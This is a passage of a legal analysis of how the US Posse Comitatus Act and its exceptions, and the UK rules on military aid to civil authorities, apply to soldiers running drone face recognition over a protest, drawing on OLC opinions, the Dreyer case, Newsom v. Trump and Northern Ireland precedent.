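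In a November 2002 opinion, the Office approved surveillance flights for an FBI investigation into domestic terrorism. Military personnel could fly the plane, operate its sensors and send the images to the FBI, while the bureau ran the investigation and told the crew which targets to focus on. The month before, the Army had provided RC-7 surveillance planes for the FBI's hunt for the people behind a series of sniper shootings. It is unclear whether the opinion concerned the same flights. Pentagon lawyers reviewed the sniper mission before Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved it, but the department did not release the order setting out the details, according to Inside the Pentagon (2002).

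Officials were careful to describe a division of labour. One told Vogel that if the plane's sensors detected the flash of a gun, a civilian agent would have to interpret the data. In the protest example, software on a military system has already picked out a face and matched it to a photograph on the list before a civilian sees anything, so much of the interpreting is already done.

The opinion closest to the protest example dates from January 2021. The Department of Homeland Security had asked for 26 kinds of military help at the Mexican border. The Defense Department approved 22 and held back four while it sought legal advice. For two of the four, National Guard members under federal command would watch screens connected to the border agency's computers. Those computers collect licence plates and other data on people and vehicles at crossings and checkpoints, and display an alert when something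 looks wrong. The soldiers would sit in an enclosed place, nearby or far away, and tell border officers about each alert. The officers would decide what to do, and the soldiers would take no part in any inspection.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Military Support for Customs and Border Protection Along the Southern Border* (2021) concluded that Congress had expressly authorised this work, so the three tests did not need to be applied. The purposes listed in section 274 did not quite fit. The nearest one covers traffic that the military first detects outside the country and follows for no more than 25 miles inside it, and some of the checkpoints were farther from the border than that. The Office therefore relied on the catch-all in section 274(c). It reasoned that the soldiers would be operating equipment, and that its earlier opinions on infrared cameras, wiretaps and FBI flights showed that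 such work was not direct participation.

Section 274(c) applies only if the soldiers do not directly participate, and the Office itself reads that condition as the *Red Feather* test. A court that thought watching the alerts was police work would therefore also find that the section does not authorise it.

The Office also relied on limits in the plan: the border agency owned the computers, the request came from a federal department, and the alerts concerned federal immigration and customs crimes. All three could be different if a city police force wanted help at a protest. But in 1991 the Office described section 274(c) as covering help to civilian law enforcement officials in general, so a local request might still qualify. In its 2021 opinion, the Office also concluded that a 2015 law allowing the military to provide "assistance" at the southern border did not exempt soldiers from the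 Act, because the word was too general.

The Instruction bans "surveillance", but the Office interpreted the word narrowly in a footnote. Because it appears beside "pursuit" and a reference to undercover agents and interrogators, the Office read it to cover only similar activities, "such as the targeting and tracking of specific individuals". The Office argued that a broader reading would make the Instruction contradict itself, because elsewhere it allows soldiers to monitor traffic near the border. On the Office's reading, soldiers may watch a checkpoint screen but may not single out and follow one person.

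That limit is hard to reconcile with the two earlier opinions. A wiretap is aimed at particular people, and in 2002 the FBI could direct the military aircraft to particular targets. The opinions are consistent only if soldiers may watch specific people but a civilian agency must choose them. The Office has not stated this rule, but if it is the rule, who writes the watchlist matters more than how far the soldier is from the crowd.

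The 1994 and 2002 opinions became public only in January 2025, when the Office released them in response to a records request, according to the ACLU's *DOJ Opinions on Domestic Military Deployment FOIA*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, stresses that the Office's analysis "is not the law". Courts can reject it, but military lawyers consult it before a flight, and a court considers the question only if someone later challenges what happened.

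Judges who have considered military aerial surveillance have mostly agreed with the Office. Besides *Bissonette*, there is *United States v. Hartley* (1986), in which Air Force personnel tracked a plane carrying marijuana and radioed other officers about it. The appeals court found their role too limited and indirect to violate the Act. None of these cases involved software that searched for suspects.

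### The Navy investigator who searched a whole state

In 2010, Steve Logan, a civilian agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service based in Georgia, and two colleagues began looking for people who shared child abuse images online. They used RoundUp, a police program that searches file-sharing networks for files whose digital fingerprints match those of known illegal images.

In 2011 Logan set the program to cover every computer in Washington State using one of these networks. It found a computer sharing several known images, and he downloaded three files from it. He then requested a subpoena for the owner's identity, writing that the area had a large Navy presence and that the suspect was probably connected to the military. The internet provider named Michael Dreyer. Logan checked and found that Dreyer had no current military ties. He sent his report to Navy colleagues in Washington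 State, who passed it to the police in Dreyer's town. The police obtained a warrant and searched his home, and a federal court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

All three judges in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Dreyer* (2014) agreed that Logan had broken the restrictions on military policing. He had broken the rules that section 275 requires rather than the criminal Act itself, which did not then name the Navy. The majority found that he had acted as an investigator, which the department's own policy forbade, and as an "independent actor" rather than in support of the police. The warrant rested mainly on his results. The local officer had confirmed Dreyer's address and checked that Logan's descriptions of the files seemed to match the crime, but had done no significant investigation of his own.

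The government argued that Logan had been looking for offenders in the Navy, which would have been a legitimate military purpose. The judges answered that he had not tried to limit the search to military personnel. They wrote that the government's logic would let Navy agents stop drivers in central Seattle in case one was a sailor. They also calculated that much of the state's civilian population lived within the area to which the program had traced Dreyer's computer, a circle about 30 miles in radius.

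The judges ruled two to one that the trial court should have excluded the evidence. According to Just Security, this was apparently the first time a federal court had done so for a violation of this kind. The majority found that Logan and other agents routinely searched this way and that the government still insisted it was lawful. Judge Kleinfeld, one of the two, wrote that the case amounted to "the military acting as a national police force".

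A majority of the court's active judges then voted to have a larger panel of eleven rehear the case. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Michael Dreyer* (2015), the majority again held that Logan had violated the rules, and added that his investigation had pervaded the work of the civilian police. His own testimony hurt the government. Asked whether he had been conducting surveillance, he replied that surveillance meant watching, whereas he had been conducting an "investigation", which was "active". Two of the eleven judges found no violation because they thought his help to the police was indirect and had a military purpose.

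But the court did not exclude the evidence. Excluding reliable evidence can free a guilty person, so US courts treat exclusion as a last resort and use it mainly to deter officials from violating constitutional rights. Dreyer did not claim that the Navy had violated his Fourth Amendment rights, since he had shared the files publicly. The court therefore asked whether exclusion was necessary to prevent future violations. It concluded that the Navy had misunderstood the rules rather than deliberately broken them. The government had also told the judges that the military was already changing its practice, and the court gave it a chance to do so.

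The decision left open the possibility of excluding evidence if violations continued. Three judges objected even to that. Writing for them in *United States v. Michael Dreyer*, Owens (2015) said courts should not exclude evidence on this ground unless Congress expressly allows it. Dreyer won the argument about the Navy's conduct, but this did not overturn his conviction.

### Who picks the suspect at the protest

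The two lines of authority do not conflict when the drone only counts the crowd. Counting is close to the aerial photography that *Red Feather* allows, it doesn't single anyone out, and it is very different from Logan's search.

Following one person through the square is harder to defend because of the Office of Legal Counsel's own footnote. If an operator clicks on a man in a red jacket and the software follows him for an hour, the military is tracking a specific individual. The government might reply that the software automatically tracks everyone in view, and that nobody is a target until a civilian asks for a particular track. By that reasoning, a system that followed all 50,000 people would be easier to justify than one that followed a single person. Logan's search was also aimed at nobody in particular, and the judges counted its breadth against him.

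The dispute over face matching is about who does the investigating, and critics can argue that the software does. Before the drone takes off, the police may have no idea whether anyone on the watchlist will come. The system scans the faces in view, picks out 68 people in the earlier calculation, and gives officers their locations. *Red Feather* treats both investigating a crime and searching an area for a suspect as active participation. The government could respond that section 275 bans direct participation "by a member" of the armed forces, and that a program is not a member. The Ninth Circuit did not let Logan rely on such a distinction, and attributed the program's search to the agent who had set it up.

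The government's stronger argument is that the officer who receives the alert still decides whether to stop anyone. The soldiers at the border checkpoints and the crew in the 2002 opinion were in the same position, and in *Hartley* the Air Force passed on what it saw while Customs agents made the arrest. But civilians made all the formal decisions in *Dreyer* too. A police officer applied for the warrant, a state judge granted it and police searched the house. The Ninth Circuit panel looked past these steps and asked how much the officer had added to the Navy's work. An officer in a crowd who has a few seconds to compare a face with a photograph may add even less. An officer who checks the person's identity, confirms that the warrant is still valid and is free to ignore the alert adds considerably more.

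The government has a stronger argument about who started the operation. In *Dreyer*, no police force had asked Logan to search Washington State. If the police request the flight, write the watchlist and set the alert threshold, the soldiers resemble the 2002 crew, who pointed their sensors where the FBI told them to, and *Dreyer* would probably not bar the operation. The comparison is less convincing if soldiers set the threshold, because it affects how many people are stopped.

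Suppose instead that a military system combines records on the city's residents, scores them for the risk of violence and sends the police a target list of the 500 people with the highest scores. No civilian has chosen these suspects, and an officer cannot easily check why a person is on the list, so the civilian decision that is supposed to make the arrangement lawful involves little independent judgment. This is close to what Logan did, and a court that followed *Dreyer* would probably find direct participation. It might also find pervasion if most of the stops that day began with a name from the list.

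Help could also become participation because of what happens after an arrest. In *United States v. Johnson* (2005), military personnel had tested a driver's blood, and the appeals court treated the test as a law enforcement activity. The Office of Legal Counsel distinguishes that case on the ground that the test produced the main evidence of guilt and the serviceman who carried it out would probably have had to testify. If prosecutors charged a protester with arson and the drone's face match was their best proof that he was at the scene, the soldier who ran the software would be in much the same position as the one who tested the blood.

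Section 271 allows the military to pass on to the police information that it collects in the normal course of operations. The Office of Legal Counsel believes that supporting the police under these statutes is itself a military operation. If so, soldiers who fly the drone for one police purpose could hand over anything else they happen to record. According to the Ninth Circuit panel, however, section 271 does not make the handover lawful if the military gathered the information unlawfully.

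The Brennan Center thinks the distinction between support and participation is too vague to keep. It notes that the distinction has made military involvement in policing routine in some areas, especially at the Mexican border, and it wants Congress to extend the Act to indirect support. In the protest example, soldiers could then not run the drone for the police without express permission from Congress. The change would also stop the wiretap translators and the FBI's sniper flights, where the case for military help was much stronger, unless Congress wrote exceptions for them.

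### Points that no court has decided

No court has decided whether a soldier who runs face recognition on a crowd is directly participating in law enforcement. The aerial surveillance cases involved cameras and human observers, and *Dreyer* involved files that people chose to share. A federal judge's 2025 ruling that the military deployment in Los Angeles violated the Posse Comitatus Act concerned troops on the ground.

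No court has decided how much an officer must do with an alert before the decision to stop someone is really the officer's own. The Ninth Circuit panel found that checking an address was too little, but in that case a Navy agent had started the investigation himself. The panel did not say whether the same check would have been enough if the police had asked for his help.

The Office of Legal Counsel reads section 274(c) as permission to watch automated alerts, and it takes "surveillance" in the Instruction to mean only the tracking of specific individuals. Both readings are also untested. The legislators' 1988 remark about property and persons could lead a judge to hold that Congress never intended section 274 to cover flights over a crowd. The government would then have to defend the drone under the three tests alone.

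The answer may also depend on the city, because *Dreyer* binds federal courts only in the western states. In *United States v. Holloway* (2013), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan and three nearby states, considered another Navy agent who had found a civilian with child abuse images and reported him to the police. It found no violation because the military took no part in the later search and arrest. That ruling is not binding precedent, so if soldiers flew the drone over Detroit instead of Seattle, a judge would have no binding decision on a software search like Logan's.

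## United States: exceptions to the ban and how it is enforced

The Posse Comitatus Act restricts a soldier who runs face recognition over a crowd only if the Act covers that soldier and the work counts as executing the law. The Act exempts whatever the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises, and it does not cover National Guard members who serve under a governor. Government lawyers also claim exceptions that the text does not mention. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tested several of these exceptions in Los Angeles, in Washington, D.C., and along the Mexican border.

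### The Insurrection Act

The Insurrection Act, whose earliest version dates from 1792, is the broadest exception Congress has written. The president can invoke it when a state's legislature or governor asks for help. He can also invoke it over a state's objection if he finds that unlawful obstructions or a rebellion make it "impracticable" to enforce federal law through the courts, or that violence or a conspiracy is depriving people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect. Another clause covers any conspiracy that "opposes or obstructs" federal law and does not require any failure by the state. Vladeck notes in *Five Questions About Domestic Use of the Military* that the president can invoke the Act without an insurrection.

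If the president invoked the Insurrection Act over the protest, soldiers could fly the drone, follow individuals, match faces and make the stops themselves. It would not matter whether they were helping the police or enforcing the law. The Fourth Amendment would still limit searches and arrests, but the Act sets no limits on surveillance.

Presidents have seldom used the Insurrection Act. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), the last time before 2025 that a president used it to call up the Guard was during the 1992 Los Angeles riots. Goitein (2022), in *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, calls the law vague but "not a blank check". Its reach depends partly on how literally a court reads it. A literal reading could cover a march that blocks the door of a federal office, because the march obstructs federal law in the ordinary sense of "obstruct". Braver and Desai (2026), in *Why the Insurrection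 Act’s Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, argue that the drafting history places substantial limits on the president. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, argues that a court must examine that history before deciding whether to defer to the president.

### Guard members under a governor, or in Washington

National Guard members can serve in three ways. A governor can call them up for state duty at the state's expense. Under Title 32 of the US Code, they perform federal missions with federal money but stay under state command. Under Title 10, they enter federal service and answer to the president. The Posse Comitatus Act applies to them only under Title 10.

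A governor could therefore order the Guard to run the whole operation at the protest, including the face matching, and the Act would not apply. The Guard could even make arrests if state law allowed. The Act would apply to the same operation as soon as the president took command. Other federal rules may still apply to Guard members under state command, as the inspector general's findings on the 2020 reconnaissance flights showed.

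People watched by a drone can have trouble finding out which kind of service its crew is performing. Lawfare's *Tracking Domestic Deployments of the U.S. Military* notes that the public often has incomplete information on troop numbers and legal authorities. It also reports that federal officials increasingly bypassed or overrode state consent in 2025.

Washington, D.C., has no governor, and the president always commands its National Guard. Since 1989, the Justice Department has nevertheless maintained that the D.C. Guard can act as a state militia does, in which case the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to it. On that view, the president could order its members to watch a protest in Washington and stop people there, but could not give regular soldiers the same order unless an exception applied. Governors can also send their own Guard members to the city under Title 32.

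In June 2020, President Trump deployed thousands of Guard members in Washington during the Black Lives Matter protests. Mirasola (2023) concludes from the available evidence that Trump relied on a power he claimed to hold directly under the Constitution, and disputes that such a power exists. During the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the D.C. Guard's commander considered relying on a different constitutional theory to send in his soldiers. In November 2025, a federal judge found that the Guard deployment that had begun in Washington that August was probably unlawful, but an appeals court let it continue while it considered the case.

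### Protecting federal property: the Los Angeles case

The government also claims that a constitutional exception to the Posse Comitatus Act lets the president use troops to protect federal buildings, staff and activities without authority from any statute. This theory could easily cover drone surveillance of a march, because most large cities have a federal courthouse or office that a march might pass.

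A federal court examined the theory after the protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025. Trump called up the California National Guard under section 12406 of Title 10, not the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 applies to an invasion, a rebellion, or a situation in which the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent 4,000 Guard members and about 700 Marines. California sued, and after a three-day trial Judge Charles Breyer of the Northern District of California ruled for the state on 2 September in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025).

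Breyer found that the troops did much more than guard buildings. Through mid-July, they accompanied immigration officers on about three quarters of their operations in and around Los Angeles. More than 300 troops supported about 200 federal agents at a marijuana farm in Mecca, over 140 miles from the city centre, though nobody had identified a specific threat there. In Carpinteria, troops helped block a road because using more agents for traffic control would have slowed the raid. About 80 troops supported federal officers as they marched through MacArthur Park with the stated aim of demonstrating federal "reach and presence".

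The task force's training slides listed twelve functions that the Act forbids, but instructors told the troops that a constitutional exception allowed four of them: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. That instruction came from the top of the Department of Defense. At trial, the government argued that troops could deploy without an actual threat, as a precaution in case federal agents were unable to do their jobs.

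Breyer found that on 10 June an Army representative emailed federal agencies advice on how to word their requests for troops. They were to write "protection" instead of "security", and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". The representative warned that the military could not perform any activity that did not fit a protection term. The new wording is close to the "detection and monitoring" that Congress permits in drug cases. Breyer treated the email as an attempt to get around the Act, and as evidence that the officials knew they were exceeding their authority. The email suggests that written requests, which should record what soldiers will do, can hide it if the military helps write them.

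Breyer first rejected the argument that section 12406 is itself an exception to the Act. No court or commentator had ever read it that way, he wrote, and the department's own list of exceptions did not include it. He then rejected the protective power, because the Act allows only exceptions that the Constitution or Congress makes "expressly", and lawyers only infer this power from the president's general duty to enforce the law. He relied on the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. He also thought the theory had no limit, because it would let troops accompany any federal employee who faced some risk, including tax inspectors.

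The government's best precedent was an 1895 case about a railway strike, in which the Supreme Court wrote that the army could be used in an emergency to compel obedience to the nation's laws. Breyer answered that the Court had not been ruling on a president's use of troops, and that the strike had halted mail and trade across much of the country. But he accepted the narrower conclusion of a 1971 Justice Department memorandum that troops would not be enforcing the law if they kept protesters from blocking federal employees' way to work.

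Under the three tests, he held that the troops had exercised compulsory power over the public through perimeters, roadblocks and shows of force. He also held that they had pervaded the work of civilian agencies by matching or outnumbering their agents. But he found no violation when a Marine handcuffed a veteran outside a federal building and held him for about 25 minutes, because the detention was isolated and the Marines handed the man over at the first opportunity.

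By this reasoning, a drone that watches a courthouse fence is probably lawful, but searching the square for 500 listed people is much harder to describe as protecting the courthouse, unless the government can show that those people threaten it. Scale also matters, because a single flight would resemble the isolated incidents that courts have excused, while a system that runs at every large protest would look more like the coordinated programme that Breyer condemned, even if each soldier did less than the Marine.

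Breyer's order barred Hegseth and the department from using troops in California to execute the laws without a valid exception. It listed eleven forbidden activities, including evidence collection and acting as informants, but the ban was not limited to them. Surveillance is not on the list, and Breyer made no finding that the troops had conducted any. A state that wanted to stop a military drone from matching faces would have to argue that this is evidence collection. The order did not require the 300 Guard members still in Los Angeles to leave, and it did not apply outside California.

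Breyer delayed the order until 12 September so the government could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit suspended it before then. In October 2025 the appeals court heard argument on the Posse Comitatus claim but did not address it in that day's order, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit upholds stay of TRO blocking Trump's federalization of California Guard*.

### The Supreme Court's order on Illinois

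Courts also had to decide whether Trump could take command of the Guard at all. In June 2025, a Ninth Circuit panel held in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) that courts should be "highly deferential" to the president on this question and ask only whether he had a plausible basis and acted in good faith. Breyer objected that a president could meet this standard by citing widespread tax avoidance and claiming that he could not enforce the tax laws.

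Trump also called up the Guard for the Chicago area, but lower courts blocked the deployment. On 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court refused in *Trump v. Illinois* to let it go ahead during the litigation. The majority concluded that "regular forces" in section 12406 probably means the regular military. On that reading, the president can use that part of the section only where the military could lawfully execute the laws but would be unable to do so. The government had not shown that the military had such authority in Illinois.

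The order weakens the protective theory. If guarding federal agents counts as executing the laws, the Posse Comitatus Act forbids it unless an exception applies. If it does not count, needing to guard them does not show that the president is unable to execute the laws, and section 12406 does not apply.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the protective power exists, whether any troops had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, or how far judges may review the president's findings. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, noted that the decision did not concern the Insurrection Act and warned that the ruling might lead presidents to use regular troops instead of the Guard. That is a real possibility for surveillance, because active-duty soldiers can fly a drone from their own base without a call-up.

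The Guard deployment in Los Angeles ended after the Illinois decision, according to Somin's *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (2026). On 23 October 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld a preliminary injunction against the 2025 call-up, as Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. The panel found that Trump's claim of a rebellion was not even "a colorable assessment", as quoted by the California governor's office in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026). Somin, a law professor, sees little immediate effect but considers the decision important because it gives the president only limited deference. The ruling does not settle the dispute, because a preliminary injunction is temporary and the panel found only that the call-up was likely illegal.

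### Military purpose and the border zones

The Act's text has no exception for military business, but courts have accepted one. Soldiers may enforce the law, even against civilians, to protect the armed forces. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit allowed military personnel to arrest a civilian on a base for drug offences. In *United States v. Chon* (2000), it allowed Navy investigators to question and search civilians away from a base because the investigators were trying to recover two trucks and some copper wire stolen from the Navy.

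Soldiers could watch the crowd under the military purpose exception if it gathered at the gates of a base. In a city centre, they would need some other military connection, such as a watchlist of people who had broken into a base. The department's rules exclude from this exception actions taken mainly to help the police or as a "subterfuge" to avoid the Act. A scan of 50,000 faces to find a few intruders would also resemble the statewide search in *Dreyer*, where the judges rejected a similar claim of military purpose.

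The administration has widened the exception by expanding military bases. Since April 2025 it has created six national defense areas in California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas by attaching federal land to existing installations. A migrant who crosses one without permission is trespassing on military property, and soldiers have arrested hundreds of people for doing so.

In April 2026 the department's general counsel asked the Justice Department whether soldiers could also arrest trespassers who had just left one of these areas. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests Outside* (2026), dated 14 August, concluded that they could, at least in the "immediate vicinity", because an arrest just outside the boundary serves the same military purpose as one just inside. It also relied on section 2672 of Title 10, passed in 2015,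 which lets the defense secretary designate personnel to protect military property and make arrests.

Section 2672 mentions duty outside military property only for civilian employees. The Office replied that this restricts where the secretary may station soldiers, but does not stop a soldier on duty inside from briefly crossing the boundary, for example to chase someone seen trying to set fire to military property. It accepted that some of the areas are mostly empty land with few signs, but thought the military still needed to protect them because a trespasser might be scouting for an attack or running a drug laboratory.

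Mirasola (2026), in *OLC’s Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act*, answers the statutory argument by pointing out that the Act requires express permission. The Office showed at most that section 2672 does not forbid soldiers to make arrests off base, which is not express permission. He notes that in 2021 the Office refused to treat another vague border law as an exception for this reason. The new opinion also leaves out the three tests the Office traditionally applied.

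He also distinguishes the court cases. In *Chon* the Navy investigated alongside civilian agencies, mainly the FBI. In another case the Office relied on, Air Force investigators running a drug sting on an airman detained his civilian wife only because she was there. None of the cases allowed soldiers to pursue civilians off base as a regular practice. His larger worry is that the government can turn a civilian job, such as border security, into a military mission and then invoke the military purpose exception. He compares this with a 2001 memorandum that treated domestic operations against terrorism as outside the Act. The Office disowned the memorandum's broad reasoning in 2008.

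Mirasola's argument about the statute is stronger. The Office's example of the arsonist is still a good one, because it would be odd if a soldier in pursuit had to stop at an unmarked line in the desert. The Office was also careful not to give a view on arrests far from the trespass in time or place.

Face recognition would make that limit harder to justify. Suppose cameras in a defense area record a trespasser's face, and a drone matches it a month later at the city protest. The Office allowed arrests outside the boundary partly because they deter future trespassers, and an arrest at the protest would do that too. If deterrence is enough, it is hard to see why distance should matter. The Office's other reasoning, about a soldier already in pursuit, would not cover this case.

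### Who can enforce the Act

In a 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel counted only two prosecutions under the Act, both of Army officers in 1879, and concluded that the courts probably acquitted both men. The Office also reads the penalty as aimed at whoever decides to use the troops rather than at the soldiers who obey. If that reading is right, the drone's operator would face little risk, and prosecutors would have to prove that someone higher up knew the flight was unlawful. An official who had first obtained a favourable opinion from the Office would have a ready defence.

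The Justice Department, which writes those opinions, would also have to bring the case. Breyer thought Congress could not have intended this, because a law meant to restrain the president would make little sense if only the president's own prosecutors could enforce it.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* concludes that compliance with the Act usually results from "military self-restraint". The Los Angeles deployment showed both the value and the weakness of relying on that restraint. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the task force, objected to the first plan for an operation in MacArthur Park, partly because it would have taken place on Father's Day, when the park would be crowded. A senior Homeland Security official questioned his loyalty to the country. The operation later went ahead in a changed form, with Hegseth's approval. Troops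 had orders to report violations of the Act, but none are known to have done so, perhaps because their instructors had told them that much of what they were doing was allowed.

Defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence that soldiers gathered unlawfully, but after *Dreyer* they are unlikely to succeed unless violations continue. Exclusion would not help the many people whom the drone recorded but who were never charged. The Act also gives them no right to sue for damages.

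To have standing to ask a court to stop the surveillance, a person must show a concrete injury. The Supreme Court made this difficult in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). After the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in 1968, President Johnson had used the Insurrection Act to send troops, who helped local authorities with surveillance. The plaintiffs argued that Army surveillance discouraged them from speaking freely. The Court held that this was not enough for standing, but that courts could hear claims from people whom unlawful military activity had actually injured or threatened with injury.

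A protester who merely appears in the drone's footage is in much the same position as the plaintiffs in *Laird*. Someone police stop because of a false match has a stronger claim, since even a brief loss of freedom is a concrete injury. But that person would have to discover that the alert came from a military system. To get an order against future flights, they would also have to show that they were likely to be stopped this way again.

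A state that objects to federal troops can sue in some cases. Breyer rejected California's claims about its policing costs and its residents' fear, but accepted that the state is injured when federal troops take over policing, a power the Constitution leaves to the states. In the protest example, the police asked for the drone, so no state would have a reason to sue unless its governor opposed the request.

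### Replacing the current law

Several scholars want Congress to rewrite these rules. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, considers the existing laws outdated and open to abuse, and proposes a single modern statute on domestic use of the military, with enforceable limits and judicial review. The current exceptions let the government choose the legal basis with the fewest conditions. A single statute could address this problem, but to do so at the protest, it would have to cover Guard members under state command as well as federal troops, and say whether remote surveillance counts as using the military.

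The Brennan Center's *Limiting the Military's Role in Law Enforcement* proposes legislation to address the Posse Comitatus Act's many exceptions and lack of effective enforcement. Braver's *Eliminating the Insurrection Act's Broadest Triggers and Deference* (2026) would remove the president's power to act against mere obstruction, end judicial deference and limit the protective power. The last change matters most for surveillance, because presidents can claim the protective power without publicly invoking the Insurrection Act.

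The case for leaving the president broad discretion rests partly on history. In 1957 President Eisenhower used the Insurrection Act to send the Army to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce court orders that desegregated its schools. If the law had required the governor's consent, Arkansas could have blocked him. The Posse Comitatus Act also shows the risk of restricting the president's use of troops, since it came from southern politicians who wanted to remove the troops protecting Black voters.

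The case for exceptions also rests on emergencies. *The Posse Comitatus Act*, a paper the US government published after the attacks of September 2001, calls the Act's restraints "anachronistic" against an unpredictable enemy. It still finds the policy behind them generally sound, but argues that Congress should have used something other than a criminal statute. In a line of cases beginning in 1827, courts have treated the president as the first judge of whether an emergency exists. He can act within hours and has access to intelligence that a judge may not see.

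These are good reasons to let a president send troops quickly when a state refuses to protect people's rights or when violence has overwhelmed its police. They are much weaker reasons for using the protest drone. Police usually know about a march of 50,000 people in advance, and somebody has to compile the watchlist and set the alert threshold before the drone takes off, so there is normally time to ask a judge. Even in an emergency, a court could review the flight afterwards and order the military to delete what it had kept.

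## United Kingdom: military help at the request of civil authorities

Britain has no statute like the Posse Comitatus Act that makes it a crime to use soldiers to enforce the law. A British court would therefore have no reason to ask whether a soldier who matches faces at a protest is taking part in policing or only supporting it. The main control applies to the request that a civil authority has to make under Military Aid to the Civil Authorities (MACA).

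Most of the rules are in Joint Doctrine Publication 02, a handbook that the armed forces wrote for themselves and for the officials who ask for their help. It is not legislation. The current version is the fourth edition, *UK Operations* (Ministry of Defence, 2022), which the chiefs of staff first issued in November 2021.

### The legal basis for sending troops

Parliament has more control over whether the army exists than over how it is used at home. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids the Crown from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament must renew the law on military discipline at least every five years. The government can deploy troops inside the country without a vote in Parliament, unless the deployment depends on emergency regulations.

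The doctrine gives three possible legal bases. Soldiers can do "military" work under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise for the Crown without an Act of Parliament. They can do work that civilians ordinarily do, such as driving ambulances during a strike, only if two members of the Defence Council, the ministry's top decision-making body, sign an order under the Emergency Powers Act 1964 declaring the work urgent and nationally important. In the gravest emergencies, the government can make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These lapse within days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them.

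Requests from the police, the border agency and customs usually rest on the royal prerogative, the legal basis that involves Parliament least. The Ministry of Defence accepts that there is no legal definition of military work and no test for it. Officials consider whether the armed forces have trained people for the task, whether those people do it as their regular job, and whether it has traditionally been military. By that reasoning, the more the armed forces buy face-matching software and train crews to use it, the more easily ministers can describe face matching as military work.

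The courts are unlikely to object to the basic power. In 1987 the Court of Appeal held that the home secretary could use the prerogative to supply a chief constable with plastic bullets and CS gas without the local police authority's agreement. The dispute was about equipment rather than troops, but the judges took a broad view of the Crown's power to keep the peace.

### From request to deployment

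A police force that wants a military drone must submit a written request, usually signed by an officer of at least chief superintendent rank. The force accepts the cost and the legal liability. A minister in the responsible government department, normally the Home Office for a police matter, must then endorse the request. Officials at the Ministry of Defence check it against their criteria and the law before a defence minister decides.

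The criteria require a definite need and a clear task. The police must have ruled out other sources of help, including other police forces and commercial firms. They must also show either that they lack the capability and could not reasonably be expected to develop it, or that they cannot deploy enough of it in time and the need is urgent. Defence ministers can waive these criteria in exceptional circumstances, such as a catastrophe or a major national event.

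Officials also weigh the politics of the request and whether the armed forces have done something similar before. Precedent makes approval more likely, so a first military face-matching flight over a British crowd would make later ones easier to approve.

Some military help does not need a minister's decision. If lives are in danger, the commander on the spot can act at once, and under the doctrine this could be a private soldier if nobody more senior is present. Police also call out bomb disposal teams directly. Neither exception would cover a surveillance flight over a march that the police had known about for weeks.

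The Ministry of Defence tells its liaison officers to encourage civil authorities to ask for the effect they need rather than particular equipment. Requests for surveillance must likewise start from the information the police need. This makes sense in a flood, when a council may not know which aircraft could help. At a protest, however, the police could ask the military to find certain people and let it choose the software. A minister might then approve the request without deciding whether the military should scan 50,000 faces to fulfil it.

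The guidance on the request form lists verbs that the military recognises, including "find", "inform" and "search", and military headquarters can help refine a draft. In Los Angeles, an Army representative suggested wording that would disguise the troops' task. The British guidance is not meant to disguise anything, since there is no ban to evade, but it can also leave a minister with a vague description of what the soldiers will do.

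According to Forces News, the civil authority remains responsible for the situation and in control of it after troops deploy, but the troops stay under their own military commanders. The police commander at the protest would decide whom to look for and whom to stop, but could not give the drone's crew a direct order.

The police would normally have to pay for military help. The Ministry of Defence charges the full cost, including the troops' basic pay, for help planned in advance, but only its extra costs in a fast-moving emergency. It charges nothing when life is at risk. These rules are somewhat flexible. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the ministry charged only its extra costs for supporting the investigation, but the full cost of its help with the clean-up. Cost probably discourages casual requests more than the written criteria do, because a police force has to pay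 from its own budget.

Soldiers on British streets have only the arrest powers of an ordinary citizen. In England and Wales, a citizen can arrest someone only for a serious enough offence, and only if it is not reasonably practicable for a police officer to do it. A soldier in a square full of police could hardly ever meet the second condition. The result is the same division of labour as in the American example, though no statute requires it.

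Northern Ireland is an exception because the Justice and Security (Northern Ireland) Act 2007 lets soldiers on duty there stop people to ask who they are and where they have been. Soldiers can also arrest a suspect and hold them for up to four hours. They could therefore do more in response to a facial recognition match there than elsewhere in the UK.

### Army files in Northern Ireland

Those powers remain from Operation Banner, the Army's deployment in support of the police in Northern Ireland from 1969 to 2007. Emergency laws let soldiers question, search and detain civilians, and the Army recorded what they learned, first on cards and later on computers. In his 1998 book *The Irish War*, the journalist Tony Geraghty described a system called Vengeful, which checked vehicles using licensing records, and another called Crucible, which held profiles of people and their families. He argued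 that the two systems together covered a largely innocent population. After the book appeared, police searched his home and prosecutors charged him under the Official Secrets Act, but the case was later dropped.

This was data fusion with 1980s technology. Soldiers at a checkpoint could ask about a car and learn who owned it and where patrols had last seen it. Sightings could be recorded even if neither the car nor its driver was under suspicion.

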